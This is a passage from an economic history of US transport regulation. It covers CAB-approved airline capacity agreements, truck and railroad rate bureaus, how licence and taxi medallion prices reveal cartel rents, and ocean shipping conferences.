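The board approved the agreement in August 1971 for one year, with two of its five members dissenting. It said in its order that competition serves the public better than letting producers allocate output among themselves, but called the approval a limited departure that the losses justified. It refused to hold an evidentiary hearing. Opponents feared that the three airlines would move the spare planes to other routes and overwhelm smaller rivals there. The board relied on the airlines' word that they would not do so on a large scale. When rivals later complained that this was happening, the board ruled that the shift was not significant, and in effect declined to make the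 airlines report where the planes had gone.

The agreement did what the airlines wanted. TWA's load factor on the four routes rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for other airlines on comparable routes without an agreement. That gap is too large for a general recovery in traffic to explain. TWA lost $18 million on the routes in the six months to March 1971 and made $4.8 million in the same months a year later. The three airlines flew 17 million fewer miles in the agreement's first six months. These figures come from Robert Timm, a new board member who supported the agreements.

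Timm also made the best argument for acting jointly. The airline with the most flights on a route attracts a larger share of the passengers than of the flights, so an airline that cuts back alone mostly loses passengers to its competitors. "No carrier management can individually cure this industry problem," he wrote. He was right about each airline's incentives, but they depended on the fare. Levine observed that at a coast-to-coast fare of $178, an extra flight needed few passengers to cover its cost. The Justice Department wanted fares to bring capacity into line with demand, and the board replied that this would take too long.

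The board had said in 1971 that it would not accept agreements longer than a year. In November 1972 it extended this one to the following April, to ease what it called the transition back to independent scheduling. By then it had approved a second agreement, among American, Eastern and Pan American on the New York–San Juan route. One of its reasons was that low fares made the route unprofitable, though it had once allowed a new airline to halve fares there. In April 1973 the board decided that excess capacity was chronic and that agreements were a "useful regulatory tool". It proposed to accept two-year terms and smaller markets, and offered to suggest suitable routes if the airlines did not.

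As the agreements expanded, the board gave more reasons for approving them. The 1971 order mentioned the environment in passing, and Whitney concedes that the board's concern was mainly economic until quite recently. By 1973 the board was citing 120 million gallons of fuel saved. In October of that year the government rationed jet fuel, and American, TWA and United agreed to cut flights in 20 markets. The board gave objectors six days and approved the agreements two days after that. It also allowed airlines to discuss dividing routes between them. United left Washington–San Diego to American, and American withdrew from Hartford–Los Angeles in return. A court would ordinarily condemn such an exchange outright if it did not have antitrust immunity.

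The Justice Department took the board to court. In April 1975 the federal appeals court in Washington decided the case, *United States of America, Petitioner, v. Civil Aeronautics Board*. The department wanted the judges to forbid any agreement whose purpose the airlines could achieve with less harm to competition. The judges declined, because Congress had told the board to weigh competition against other goals. They also accepted that an emergency excused the hasty approval of October 1973. But they set aside the board's July 1974 renewal of the agreements, which had passed by three votes to two, because the board still had not tested its central assumption that airlines cutting flights independently would abandon quiet routes and bunch their departures at busy hours. The board had never asked the airlines what they would do on their own.

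An administrative law judge had meanwhile held the full hearing that the board refused in 1971, and ruled in November 1974 that the original, economically motivated agreements were against the public interest. The last approved extension ended in June 1975. Congress revived the practice once, after the attacks of September 2001, when a temporary antitrust exemption let Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines jointly reduce seats between Hawaii's main islands.

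The board's approval of the agreements can be explained without corruption. Its members were reluctant at first, and they opened the talks to observers. But as long as they kept approving agreements on the main routes, they could not find out what would have happened without one. The evidence they had was the airlines' losses and forecasts. The pressure to look further came from judges and from the Justice Department, which had no stake in the industry's health.

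### Hearings and repeal

Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee began hearings on the board in February 1975, while the agreements were still in effect. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* traces the hearings to new board guidelines that would have ended cheap charter fares across the Atlantic. Kennedy (1976), in *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*, counted ten days of public hearings and 72 witnesses. The acting secretary of transportation testified for deregulation, so the Ford administration and a leading Democrat agreed on it from the start.

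President Ford's bill followed in October. Parts of the White House's *Aviation Act of 1975* (1975) look like a direct response to cases such as World's. Unless the board dismissed an application on its merits, it would have to schedule a hearing within 60 days and normally decide within ten months, or twelve for a major case. If it missed the deadline, the applicant would get the certificate automatically. The board could still reject an application, but not by leaving it undecided.

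Levine thought in the spring of 1976 that deregulation would not pass. The airlines preferred to keep struggling rather than risk bankruptcy, manufacturers sold more planes when airlines flew them half empty, and the chairmen of the key committees were opposed. But the opposition was already weakening. The board's own review committee recommended deregulation, and by 1977 the board had concluded that its form of regulation no longer served the public. United, the largest airline, dropped its opposition in September 1976, and FEE reports that Airwest and Continental had joined it by June 1977. Stigler's theory has particular trouble explaining why an agency would argue for giving up its own powers.

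Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the board in 1977 and 1978, recalls in *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* that deregulation was under way before Congress acted. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 then phased out control of fares and entry, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

### How deregulation turned out

The Mercatus Center summarizes the results of deregulation as generally lower fares and a greater number and variety of services. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that travellers gained about $6 billion a year, in 1977 dollars, from lower fares and more frequent flights. GAO had expected lower fares but warned that some routes might have fewer flights. Many routes had more flights, because airlines began to collect passengers from many cities at hub airports, which let them fill planes on routes that could not support frequent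 direct service.

Part of the fall in fares after 1978 would have happened without deregulation. The average fare per mile, adjusted for inflation, had already been dropping for decades, and the trend did not visibly steepen afterwards. This is a weaker objection to estimates like Morrison and Winston's, which compare fares with what the board would have set under the same conditions. The earlier trend may also be a poor guide to what fares would have done after 1978, because much of it came from the switch to jets, which airlines could make only once, and fuel prices soared just as deregulation began.

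New America accepts that prices fell at first, but holds that in exchange Americans got worse service, older planes and more disruption, and large parts of the country lost good connections. Some of this is the trade-off Levine described, in which passengers give up comfort for a lower fare. The people in places that lost connections, however, are not the ones who get the cheap tickets on busy routes. Levine had proposed paying airlines directly to serve such places, which he thought would cost less than restricting the whole market.

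His forecast about competition has proved less accurate. He expected only three or four airlines to fly a typical big route, with many others ready to enter if fares rose, since an airline could start by painting a new sign on a plane and arranging landing rights. Newcomers arrived in the early 1980s, but many failed, and the survivors grew and merged. One airline often came to run most of the flights at a hub. Passengers who only change planes there can usually choose a different airline and hub, but people who live nearby have less choice and have tended to pay more, a difference known as the hub premium.

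Airline concentration was already high under the board, when 11 trunk airlines carried nearly 90 percent of domestic traffic and nobody could legally join them. Paul Dempsey (2008), a long-standing critic of deregulation, describes the industry as very highly concentrated. Gifford and Kudrle (2018), in *How Is Competition Policy Coping with Atlantic Area Airline Markets?*, agree that concentration has been very high for decades on both sides of the Atlantic. They add that competition authorities approved mergers and alliances that appear to have increased the airlines' market power. So some of what disappoints the critics results from permissions officials gave after 1978, this time under merger law.

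## Collective price-setting: the truck and railroad rate bureaus

In 1944 Georgia asked the U.S. Supreme Court for permission to sue about twenty railroads, alleging that they had conspired through some sixty rate bureaus to fix freight rates that favoured other states' ports over its own. A rate bureau is an association of carriers that sets freight rates jointly and files them with a regulator, in this case the ICC. Because the ICC already had power over railroad rates, it was unclear whether antitrust law also applied. The court let the case go ahead in 1945. According to LexPlug's *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad*, Georgia could seek an order against the conspiracy but could not ask the court to set aside the rates.

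Railroads could charge a rate the ICC accepted and still break the law by agreeing on it with each other. Truckers had the same problem. Since 1935 the law had required them to file their rates with the ICC, and they organized regional bureaus to do it (GAO 1978). In the 1940s the Justice Department began to challenge these arrangements in court.

Congress protected the bureaus from antitrust law in June 1948 by passing the Reed-Bulwinkle Act. Carriers that wanted to set rates jointly had to submit to the ICC an agreement describing how they would do it. If the ICC found that an exemption would further the "national transportation policy", it had to approve the agreement, and antitrust law then did not apply to anything the carriers did in keeping with it. In return, the bureau had to keep records and let the ICC investigate it. Every member also kept the right of independent action, which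 allowed it to charge a different rate from the one its group had agreed on.

President Truman had vetoed the bill, calling its standard for approval vague (Truman Library, 1948). He also objected that the ICC would approve a procedure without being able to foresee what carriers would do under it, while the immunity would cover all their later joint decisions. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, had to approve each agreement that airlines filed. Truman also warned that bureaus could exercise a "powerful deterrent influence" on any carrier that wanted to file a lower rate on its own. Congress overrode the veto on June 17, one of three it overrode within four days, according to TIME's *National Affairs*.

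### A rate cut on its way through the bureau

Suppose one of the three truckers on the $70 route wanted to charge $65 in the early 1970s. If it used the bureau's procedure, the bureau added the proposal to its list of pending business and notified shippers and the other members. A committee of truckers then voted. If the committee approved, the bureau published the new rate and filed it with the ICC. Anyone could protest the rate, including for being too low, and the ICC could suspend it while it investigated. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, observed in 1972 that suspending a rate usually began a long and costly proceeding, often with private negotiation alongside it. In 1976 the ICC gave bureaus at most 120 days to dispose of a proposal, so some had presumably taken longer.

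In effect, the trucker was asking its competitors for permission to undercut them, though it didn't have to. According to a Justice Department filing, the ICC interpreted the "free and unrestrained" right of independent action to mean that each member could either use the committee procedure or set the rate itself.

Even a trucker acting independently normally published its rate through the bureau, which told the other members first. *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry* (Breen 1982), a paper by an FTC economist, explains that the bureau held the proposal back while the other members decided whether they wanted the same rate, so they could match a cut before it took effect.

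On the $70 route, this notice alone is enough to prevent the cut. A trucker who cuts the rate to $65 by surprise earns $875 a week until the other two match it. If all three start charging $65 on the same day, each carries about 12 loads a week and earns about $292, less than the $300 it earned before. A trucker who expects to be matched will therefore leave the rate alone, even if nobody votes against a cut or makes threats.

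Bureaus could also protest to the ICC against their own members' rate cuts. In 1973 seven bureaus protested 199 of 7,468 independent actions, or 2.7 percent. A judge in *Motor Carriers Traffic Ass'n v. United States*, as reproduced by Cetient, cited these figures and thought they showed no threat to independent action. But in one twelve-month period the Middle Atlantic bureau protested 46 of its members' actions, and in 34 of those cases the ICC rejected or suspended the rate or the trucker withdrew it. A bureau that succeeds this often doesn't need to protest many cuts, because its members learn which ones to avoid.

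Still, 7,468 departures in a year are too many for a cartel with complete control. Breen notes that independent actions typically concerned goods shipped by the full truckload, and much less often the general rates for small shipments, which share a truck with other customers' freight. The small-shipment business was also more concentrated. Although the industry had over 16,000 firms in 1976, the four largest carried 60 to 65 percent of such freight on the major routes. The bureaus probably had firm control over rates for small shipments but only weak control over rates for full loads.

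In 1976 the ICC ordered that bureaus protesting their members' independent actions would lose antitrust immunity, although it said it had found no "flagrant abuse" of protests (Justia reproduces part of the order). The Fourth Circuit (1977), a federal appeals court, upheld the ban. The ban came nearly thirty years after Congress guaranteed independent action. It stopped bureaus from openly opposing such action, but they could still give rivals advance notice.

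### What happened to rates

Congress had exempted the hauling of many farm products from the ICC's control of rates and entry. The Department of Agriculture found that truck rates for poultry fell by about a third after courts ruled in the 1950s that the exemption covered dressed and frozen poultry. The rulings removed licensing and rate regulation together, so the drop doesn't show how much the bureaus alone had raised rates. Several later studies cited by Breen found that regulated rates in general would have to fall by roughly 20 percent to reach the competitive level.

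The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 provided a larger test by making it easier for new carriers to enter trucking. Before the Act, a newcomer had to prove that existing service was inadequate. According to the Justice Department's account in the GAO study, the ICC had historically not let applicants justify a new service by promising lower rates. Under the Act, an applicant had to show only that its service would meet a public need, and objectors had to prove that it would harm the public interest. Breen reports the results, which began to appear before the Act because the ICC had already relaxed its policy.

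| | Fiscal year 1976 | July 1980 to June 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications for operating authority | 6,746 | 29,311 |
| Share granted in whole or part | 69.8% | 95.4% |
| Grants to new truckers | 468 | 2,452 |

The Act also let a trucker raise or lower its rates by 10 percent without ICC review if it had not discussed them with competitors. It forbade bureaus to protest any individual trucker's rate. The ICC went further and let members tell the bureau to file a rate cut without warning other members, so that the trucker cutting its rate would have time to profit from it.

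Discounts spread quickly. Overnite, for example, took 10 percent off its rates for small shipments, or 15 percent if the customer brought the freight to its dock. But published rates kept rising. *Wall Street Journal* figures that Breen cites show an increase of about 17 percent in the Act's first year, or 12 percent after discounts. The 12 percent increase roughly matched general inflation, so on these figures truck rates did not fall in real terms at first. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation* (1986), which advocates deregulation, cites a survey by the economist Thomas Gale Moore that found rates 11 to 25 percent lower by 1983.

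A weak economy could have produced some of the same discounts, since the Act became law when truck traffic was at its lowest point of the slump. Breen answers this by comparing that slump with the 1974–75 recession. The tonnage of small shipments fell less in the later slump, yet discounts on them were larger and even the biggest truckers offered them. He also found no evidence that independent cuts usually became widespread in recessions. But Breen compared only two slumps, and much of the fall that Moore reported came during another recession, so the size of deregulation's effect is less certain than its direction.

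It is harder to say how much of the change came from limiting antitrust immunity. Truckers could still vote together on one another's rates until 1984, and by then rates had already fallen, so easier entry and better protection for independent action must have caused most of the early decline. A later comparison of trucking within states, most of which kept their own regulation long after 1980, also suggests that immunity mattered little for full loads. Full-load rates were over 32 percent higher in states that regulated rates strictly, but they had no significant relationship with antitrust immunity, apparently because truckers gain little from agreeing on rates when anyone can buy a truck and undercut them.

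### The case for the bureaus

According to the ICC, the bureaus gave shippers a place to comment on rates and early notice of changes, published their members' price lists, and spared the ICC from dealing with thousands of truckers one at a time. Published rates were also meant to prevent discrimination. The ICC's chairman told a Senate hearing in 1977 that in a free market the largest shippers would force their rates down, and truckers would recover the money from small shippers.

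He had a point. From April 1980 to April 1981, general increases on full truckloads ranged from 6.7 to 14 percent, while rates for the smallest shipments rose by 12 to 24.8 percent. These figures leave out discounts, and small shipments cost more per pound to handle. Truckers also began to offer discounts to shippers they named in their filings. Some of this was the discrimination that the bureaus' defenders had predicted, though a shipper who fills a truck in both directions costs less to serve.

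Defenders also argued that profits on busy routes paid for service to small towns. The ICC surveyed service to these towns over the first six months after the Act and found it mostly unchanged. Where it had changed, more shippers reported improvement than decline. The American Trucking Associations objected, fairly, that the survey did not cover prices. There is some evidence on prices from Florida, which stopped regulating trucking within the state on the day the federal Act became law. ICC staff found that truckers there still listed rates for small communities, and that many of the sampled rates had fallen. The subsidy may never have been large. In 1976, when the bureaus were still in full operation, GAO found that some truckers avoided small shipments because they thought the rates didn't cover the cost.

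Others feared that competition would ruin the industry. After a commission created by the 1980 Act recommended ending collective ratemaking, *Financial Stability in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Davis and Dillard 1983) examined the bureaus' role in keeping truckers solvent. The Teamsters union counted 416 unionized trucking firms that closed between August 1980 and June 1981. Breen doubted that the ICC regulated all of them, and more than five times as many new truckers received licences in about the same period.

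The bureaus' best argument concerned freight that needs more than one carrier. If a shipment travels on one railroad from Chicago to Memphis and on another to Atlanta, the two have to agree on how to hand it over and divide the payment. Setting prices separately can leave the customer worse off, since each railroad may add its own markup without considering how much traffic the other loses as a result. But this argument only justifies talks between railroads that form a single route, and doesn't justify including a competitor with its own line from Chicago to Atlanta.

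### How the immunity shrank

Congress eventually made roughly that distinction. A 1976 law restricted the railroads' bureaus, and the Staggers Act of October 1980 tightened the limits. The current U.S. Code bars a railroad from discussing or voting on another railroad's rates for trips entirely over that other railroad's line. For a trip over several lines, only railroads that can practicably take part may discuss the rate, and those on competing routes between the same two places may not discuss it with each other. Bureaus must record every meeting and send the recordings and votes to the regulator.

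Average rail rates, adjusted for inflation, fell by roughly half over the next two decades. The narrower immunity caused only part of the decline. The Staggers Act also let railroads sign confidential contracts with individual shippers. The average fell partly because railroads carried more long-distance coal, which is cheap to ship per ton-mile.

The Ford administration had already drafted a bill to end antitrust immunity for most truck rate agreements, Lynn told the president in *Reform of Truck Regulation*. The 1980 Act moved more slowly. From 1981 only truckers licensed to carry the freight could vote on its rate, and from 1984 they could no longer discuss or vote on one another's individual rates. Bureaus had to open their meetings to the public and, on request, reveal who had proposed a change and how members voted. Congress stated in the Act that protective regulation had led to "some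 anticompetitive pricing".

The statute that had let the ICC approve almost every applicant under earlier chairmen also left it enough discretion to slow these reforms. Under Reese Taylor, who became chairman in mid-1981, the agency began to treat some discounts as discriminatory or predatory. Taylor wanted to suspend price cuts by Roadway Express, which had just entered the Northwest and was offering up to 50 percent off eastbound freight. Breen thought predation very unlikely, because Roadway was the newcomer, several established truckers matched its discounts, and eastbound trucks would otherwise have returned partly empty.

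Truckers could still agree on general rate increases and on classifications, which group goods by how hard they are to carry. The Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the ICC in 1996, worried that bureaus were setting these general rates artificially high so that members could advertise discounts from them, according to its *Rate Bureau Agreements*. Before 1980 most shippers had paid the bureau's rates, Truckinginfo reports. The Board's first remedy was to require a "truth in rates" notice whenever a trucker referred to the bureau's rates. In October 1999 four bureaus withdrew proposed increases that the Board was investigating, according to the Surface Transportation Board (1999).

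In May 2007 the Board ended the truck bureaus' antitrust immunity. It ruled that collective ratemaking led to an "inevitable" reduction in competition, in a decision quoted in Transport Topics' *STB Ends Antitrust Immunity for Trucking Rate Bureaus*. The classification committee's parent association appealed, and Work Truck reported that its protection would end on January 1, 2008. In *Oral Statement of Charles D. Nottingham* (2007), the Board's chairman told senators that an immunity should not outlast the circumstances that justified it. A 1995 law had made such a decision possible, and a later amendment required the Board to review each approved agreement every five years.

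For truckers, the U.S. Code's *49 USC 13703* still allows the Board to approve collective ratemaking that it finds in the public interest, but truckers who set rates together without a new approval have no immunity under it. The railroads kept more of their immunity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Railroad Antitrust Enforcement Act* (2007) backed a bill to remove their remaining exemptions, but the exemption for approved rate agreements was still in force on November 15, 2026, when the U.S. Code's *Rate agreements* was last checked. It also prevents plaintiffs who allege a wider conspiracy from using discussions that complied with an approved agreement as evidence.

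Congress also kept immunity for railroad mergers that the Board approves and for approved pooling, in which carriers share equipment, traffic or earnings. *Written Statement of the Surface Transportation Board Before the Antitrust Modernization Commission* (Atkins 2005) describes a pool of specialized flatcars that ten large railroads share through a company called TTX. The Justice Department opposed the pool in 1989. After another decade with no sign of significant harm to competition, the department took no part in the next review, and in 2004 the Board renewed the pool for ten years.

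## What the price of a licence reveals about cartel profits

Estimates of how much truck regulation cost shippers depend on what rates would have been without it, which is always open to dispute. Another kind of evidence is the price truckers paid each other for certificates, the ICC's permits to carry particular goods on particular routes. A certificate bought on its own came with no trucks, depots or staff. If a permit costs little to issue but sells for a high price, its buyers must expect it to bring them a rent.

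The price also depends on how long they expect the rent to last. Suppose a licence yields a rent of *R* dollars a year, investors can earn a yearly return of *r* elsewhere, and there is a chance *h* each year that the protection ends and the licence becomes worthless. Someone who pays *V* for it can expect to collect *R* and to lose *hV* in an average year. Buyers will bid the price up until that is no better than investing the money elsewhere:

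*R* − *hV* = *rV*, so *V* = *R*/(*r* + *h*).

If a licence earns a rent of $100,000 a year, other investments return 10 percent and the protection is certain to last, the licence sells for $1 million. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the protection will end, the licence sells for $500,000. An economist who wrongly assumed that the protection was permanent would infer from the $500,000 price that the rent was $50,000 a year, half its true size.

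On the $70 trucking route, each of the three firms collects a rent of $300 a week, or $15,600 a year. At a 10 percent return, a permanent licence for the route would sell for $156,000. Someone who bought out one of the firms at that price would have to keep charging $70 just to earn a normal return, so a firm can charge high rates and still earn only ordinary profits.

### What truckers paid for certificates

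In *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (1977), Kafoglis described a similar puzzle. Truckers were spending millions of dollars a year on existing certificates, even though they supposedly earned only a competitive return on their equipment and the ICC pointed out that it approved most applications for new certificates. Kafoglis explained that the ICC seldom approved an application that threatened an existing trucker's finances. Most new certificates were narrow, covering a single new factory for instance, so anyone who wanted a substantial business usually had to buy an existing certificate. Firms already operating in 1935, however, could get certificates automatically if they documented their earlier service, according to Econlib.

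The ICC released figures on 43 certificates sold between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had paid a total of $776,800 for them and sold them, after an average of ten years, for $3,844,100. That is a gain of 17 percent a year, or 13 percent after inflation. Kafoglis warned against relying on the exact figures, because the sample was small and included only certificates that had sold. The ICC's accountants had noticed in 1972 that certificates tended to gain value, but were "undecided as to the underlying cause of the increase".

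Thomas Gale Moore estimated in 1978, from 23 sales, that certificates were worth about 15 percent of a trucker's annual revenue. Applying that share to the whole industry's 1972 revenue put the value of expected future rents at $5.5 billion to $7.9 billion in 1986 dollars. Twenty-three sales is a small sample, but the American Trucking Associations had arrived at 15 to 20 percent in a 1974 report on accounting, and the trade association had little reason to suggest that its members overcharged.

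The reforms around 1980 tested these estimates. If certificates were valuable because they kept competitors out, they should have lost most of their value once the ICC began to let nearly everyone in. Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, cites Moore's later finding that the average price in samples of sales fell from $500,000 in the mid-1970s to $15,000 in 1982. Mabley and Strack, in *Deregulation*, give the example of Wilson Freight, which paid $2.4 million for the right to serve Cincinnati to Atlanta and sold it about six years later for $6,000. They doubt that the recession alone could have caused such a fall. A recession lowers profits for a few years, but the buyer of a certificate is paying for the profits expected in all future years.

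The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, required truckers to write the value of their interstate certificates down to zero. Mabley and Strack put these write-offs at about $775 million for firms with revenues above $1 million. The trade association's ratio implied that the same firms' certificates had been worth $5.1 billion to $6.8 billion. Much of the gap arose because truckers that had never bought their certificates had nothing on their books to write off.

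An estimate based on share prices is lower than Moore's. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, found that announcements of deregulation reduced the value of trucking firms by 8 to 19 percent. For the 32 firms in the sample, the loss was about 8 percent of annual revenue, roughly half of Moore's ratio. But share prices react only to news, and the ICC had been letting in more competitors since 1975, so investors had probably already lowered their valuations of the firms.

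### How owners and drivers divided the rent

The prices of certificates and shares reflect only the rent that went to owners, and drivers in the Teamsters union took more of the rent than owners did. The ICC decided on requests for higher rates mainly by comparing truckers' operating costs with their revenue, so firms that raised wages could use the added cost to justify charging more. Keeping new firms out of the industry also protected wages from low-wage competitors, as it did in the airline industry.

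Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, estimated the drivers' share of the rent from how wages changed after deregulation. Union drivers had earned about 50 percent more than nonunion drivers. Afterwards the gap was less than 30 percent, which cost union drivers between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Rose estimated that union workers had been taking about two-thirds of the rent, while nonunion drivers had gained little or nothing. The recession of the early 1980s also weakened the union, but it hurt nonunion drivers too, so it can't easily explain why the gap narrowed.

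Moore earlier estimated the Teamsters' gains at $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion a year in 1986 dollars, attributing the whole 50 percent wage premium to regulation. That estimate was probably too high, because unions raise wages in unregulated industries as well. The premium that remained after deregulation was about the same as the average union premium for blue-collar workers across the economy.

### Taxi medallions

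Many cities have limited the number of taxis by requiring each one to have a medallion, a permit that its owner can usually sell. In 1971 Edmund Kitch and two colleagues used medallion prices to estimate the rents from Chicago's taxi regulation at $115 million in 1986 dollars. In New York, one medallion sold for $1.26 million. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that the value of the city's medallions rose by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, while the Dow Jones share index returned 1,675 percent.

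At a 10 percent return, that price implies a rent of $126,000 a year if buyers expected the rent neither to grow nor to end. But the price had risen by about 9 percent a year for 38 years, and buyers may have expected it to keep rising. If they expect the rent to grow at a yearly rate *g*, the formula becomes *V* = *R*/(*r* + *h* − *g*). With growth of 5 percent, a rent of only $63,000 a year would justify a price of $1.26 million. A high price can therefore reflect expected growth in rents as much as current rents.

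Lending can also raise the price of a licence, because a loan lets a buyer bid more than their savings would allow. Most owners had bought their medallions, and many had borrowed against them, according to Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*. As long as prices are rising, the lender feels safe, because it can sell the medallion if the owner stops paying.

Then Uber and similar services began carrying passengers in cars without medallions. By May 2015 the medallion market was close to collapse, according to a *USA Today* report summarized by Living Economics, and lenders had foreclosed on many owners whose medallions were worth less than their debts. If the price halved, an owner who had borrowed $1 million against a $1.2 million medallion would owe $400,000 more than it was worth, and would have less fare income to pay the interest. This happened even though New York had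 not repealed its limit on medallions, so the *h* in the formula has to include every way the protection can end, including competition from services the rule doesn't cover.

Banks had also relied on the value of trucking certificates when making loans. The Senate Finance Committee's *1981-82 Miscellaneous Tax Bills V* (1981) reproduces a letter from Citibank, in which the bank said it used to lend more against a firm's trucks because the certificates gave the bank hidden protection. It now considered the certificates virtually worthless.

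### What the price leaves out

A licence may be worth nothing to its owner if workers take all of the rent. Railroads earned an average return of 2.2 percent on shareholders' equity from 1970 to 1975, while their unions kept wages and staffing well above competitive levels, so a low price for a railroad would have been poor evidence that regulation was harmless.

Firms can also use up the rent by competing on service, as airlines did under the Civil Aeronautics Board. On the trucking route, extra trips left only $20 a week of rent, so the three licences together would have sold for about $10,400, even though customers were still paying $70 a load.

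Other certificates were valuable for reasons that had little to do with high rates. Rentar Industries, which hauled meat, was allowed to carry goods east from Colorado but couldn't get permission to carry them west. It bought a bankrupt carrier's certificate for $213,000 so that its trucks would not have to make the westbound trip empty. That price reflected lower costs rather than cartel profits. Customers still paid for regulation, because without it Rentar could have filled the trucks without buying a certificate. Kafoglis suspected that speculation explained some prices too, since certificates resold within a few years had gained value fastest.

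The price of a licence measures how much a limit is worth to licence holders, whether or not the limit benefits anyone else. Some licences, such as those for radio, would be scarce and valuable even if the government issued as many as the airwaves could hold without interference. On the trucking route, each firm's licence would still sell for $156,000 if damage to people along the road justified the limit of 30 loads a week.

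The method fails when holders cannot sell their licences. A permit that an agency gives away and bars from resale may be worth as much as a taxi medallion, but it has no price to observe. Economists then have to estimate its value from share prices, or from how hard the holders fight to keep the rules.

### The transitional gains trap

Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, observed that many government programmes designed to help an industry don't seem to make its members any better off. He argued that the benefit went to whoever was in the industry when the programme began. Someone who receives a $1 million licence free gains $1 million. Someone who later buys it at that price collects $100,000 a year, the same 10 percent the money would have earned elsewhere. The buyer is no richer for the programme but would lose the $1 million if it ended, so has good reason to defend it.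 Customers, meanwhile, keep paying high prices.

The truckers who sold certificates between 1967 and 1971 had done better than Tullock's theory predicts for later buyers, perhaps because the rents grew faster than they had expected. Those who bought just before the reforms did as badly as the theory predicts.

Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concluded that the harm from restrictive licensing is irreversible. He argued that New York could not deregulate its taxis without wiping out the savings of owner-drivers. Phasing out the restrictions would not help much, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin had found a partial solution by giving new licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers.

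Kay's conclusion was too strong, because Congress had already wiped out billions of dollars in the value of trucking certificates. Owners and the Teamsters fought the reforms at the ICC, in court and in Congress. But Rose notes that the trade association was divided. It also included contract truckers and companies that hauled their own goods, which wanted fewer restrictions on their business.

The losers then asked for compensation. Rentar told senators in May 1981 that it had carried its certificates on its books at $2.8 million, that an appraisal had valued them at $26 million, and that banks had accepted them as collateral. Senator Bob Packwood, who had helped lead the 1980 Act through the Senate, said Congress had in essence "taken away a property right without compensation".

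Courts had been less sympathetic. After Washington State opened its trucking industry to newcomers in the 1930s, a federal appeals court refused to let a trucker deduct the loss of its "monopoly rights" from its taxes, on the grounds that nobody can own a property right in legislation. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of Tax Bills* (1981) recounts the case and raises the question of whether firms that had profited from their certificates for years deserved the same relief as recent buyers.

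Congress settled on a tax deduction spread over five years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Deduction for motor carrier operating authority*, the amount depended on the certificate's adjusted basis, roughly what the holder had paid for it. So the relief went mainly to the later buyers Tullock described, and a firm that had received its certificates free in 1935 could deduct little or nothing. Even for buyers, the deduction offset only part of the loss.

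Full compensation would have been harder to justify. A buyer who paid $500,000 for a licence that yielded $100,000 a year in rent earned 20 percent a year while the protection lasted. Half of that return was payment for the 10 percent chance of repeal each year. If Congress had promised from the start to refund the full value of any licence it abolished, buyers could have ignored that risk and would have paid $1 million for the same licence.

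## Agreements on rates and capacity in ocean shipping

On routes to and from the United States, existing shipping lines could legally fix their rates together, but any new line could start a service without a licence. Ocean shipping therefore shows how much antitrust immunity helps a cartel when the government doesn't also keep newcomers out.

Liner shipping provides regular sailings between fixed ports on a published timetable, and now mostly carries containers. A liner conference is an agreement among the lines on a route to charge common rates, known as a tariff. Some conferences also fixed how often each member sailed, or pooled and divided the members' earnings. Monteiro (2023) traces the first conference to the tea trade between Calcutta and the United Kingdom in 1875.

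The law did not keep outsiders off a route, so conference members tried to stop merchants from using them. From 1877 the Calcutta lines offered deferred rebates, which returned part of a merchant's payments only if the merchant shipped everything with the conference. Suppose a merchant spends $1,000 a month on freight, and the lines pay back 10 percent of each half-year's spending after another six months of loyalty. By the end of the year the lines owe the merchant $1,200. If an outsider with a single ship then carried a month's goods for free, the merchant would still be worse off, because it would save $1,000 in freight but lose the $1,200 in rebates.

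Loyalty contracts gave an immediate discount to customers who promised to use only conference ships. If an outside line kept sailing anyway, the members could send a "fighting ship" at about the same time as the outsider's ship. It charged rates low enough to take the outsider's cargo, and the members shared the losses.

### Supervision in the United States

In the Shipping Act of 1916, Congress outlawed deferred rebates and fighting ships but let lines fix rates, pool cargo and divide routes if a new federal Shipping Board approved the agreement first. Conferences then made heavy use of loyalty contracts, according to an American submission to the OECD published by the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that lines could not use these contracts to stifle outside competition, but Congress allowed them again, with conditions, in 1961.

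The 1961 law also told the board's successor, the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), to consider the public interest before approving an agreement. *The Effectiveness of Collusion Under Antitrust Immunity* (Clyde and Reitzes 1995) describes how this standard grew stricter and was then dropped. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the FMC's presumption against any agreement that conflicted with antitrust policy, unless the lines could show a serious transport need or an important public benefit. This test was nearly the same as one the Civil Aeronautics Board had adopted in 1952. The lines complained that the test blocked useful joint ventures as well as rate agreements, and the Shipping Act of 1984 shifted the burden of proof to the FMC. An agreement now took effect automatically after 45 days unless the FMC went to court and argued that it would probably cause an unreasonable rise in cost or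 cut in service. As of 1995, the FMC had never gone to court to block an agreement on these grounds.

In return, conferences had to admit any line that wanted to join and let members take independent action, usually on ten days' notice. Every line also had to file its rates with the FMC and charge exactly those rates. Congress wanted to stop large customers from getting special deals, but the rule also banned secret discounts, the usual way to cheat on a cartel. From 1985 to mid-1989 the FMC assessed more than $12 million in penalties for such discounts and other filing violations. The FMC was enforcing the conferences' prices "at no cost to the cartel", as Clyde and Reitzes put it.

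Public discounts were legal but easy to match. In one transpacific conference, members filed 69,775 independent rates between 1985 and 1988, and other members filed 45,401 rates to match them.

### How confidential contracts weakened the conferences

The 1984 Act also authorized service contracts, in which a customer promises a certain amount of cargo over a set period in return for an agreed rate. The main terms were public, and any customer in a similar position could claim them. Most conferences barred members from signing such contracts individually, but some Asian conferences allowed it between late 1984 and early 1986.

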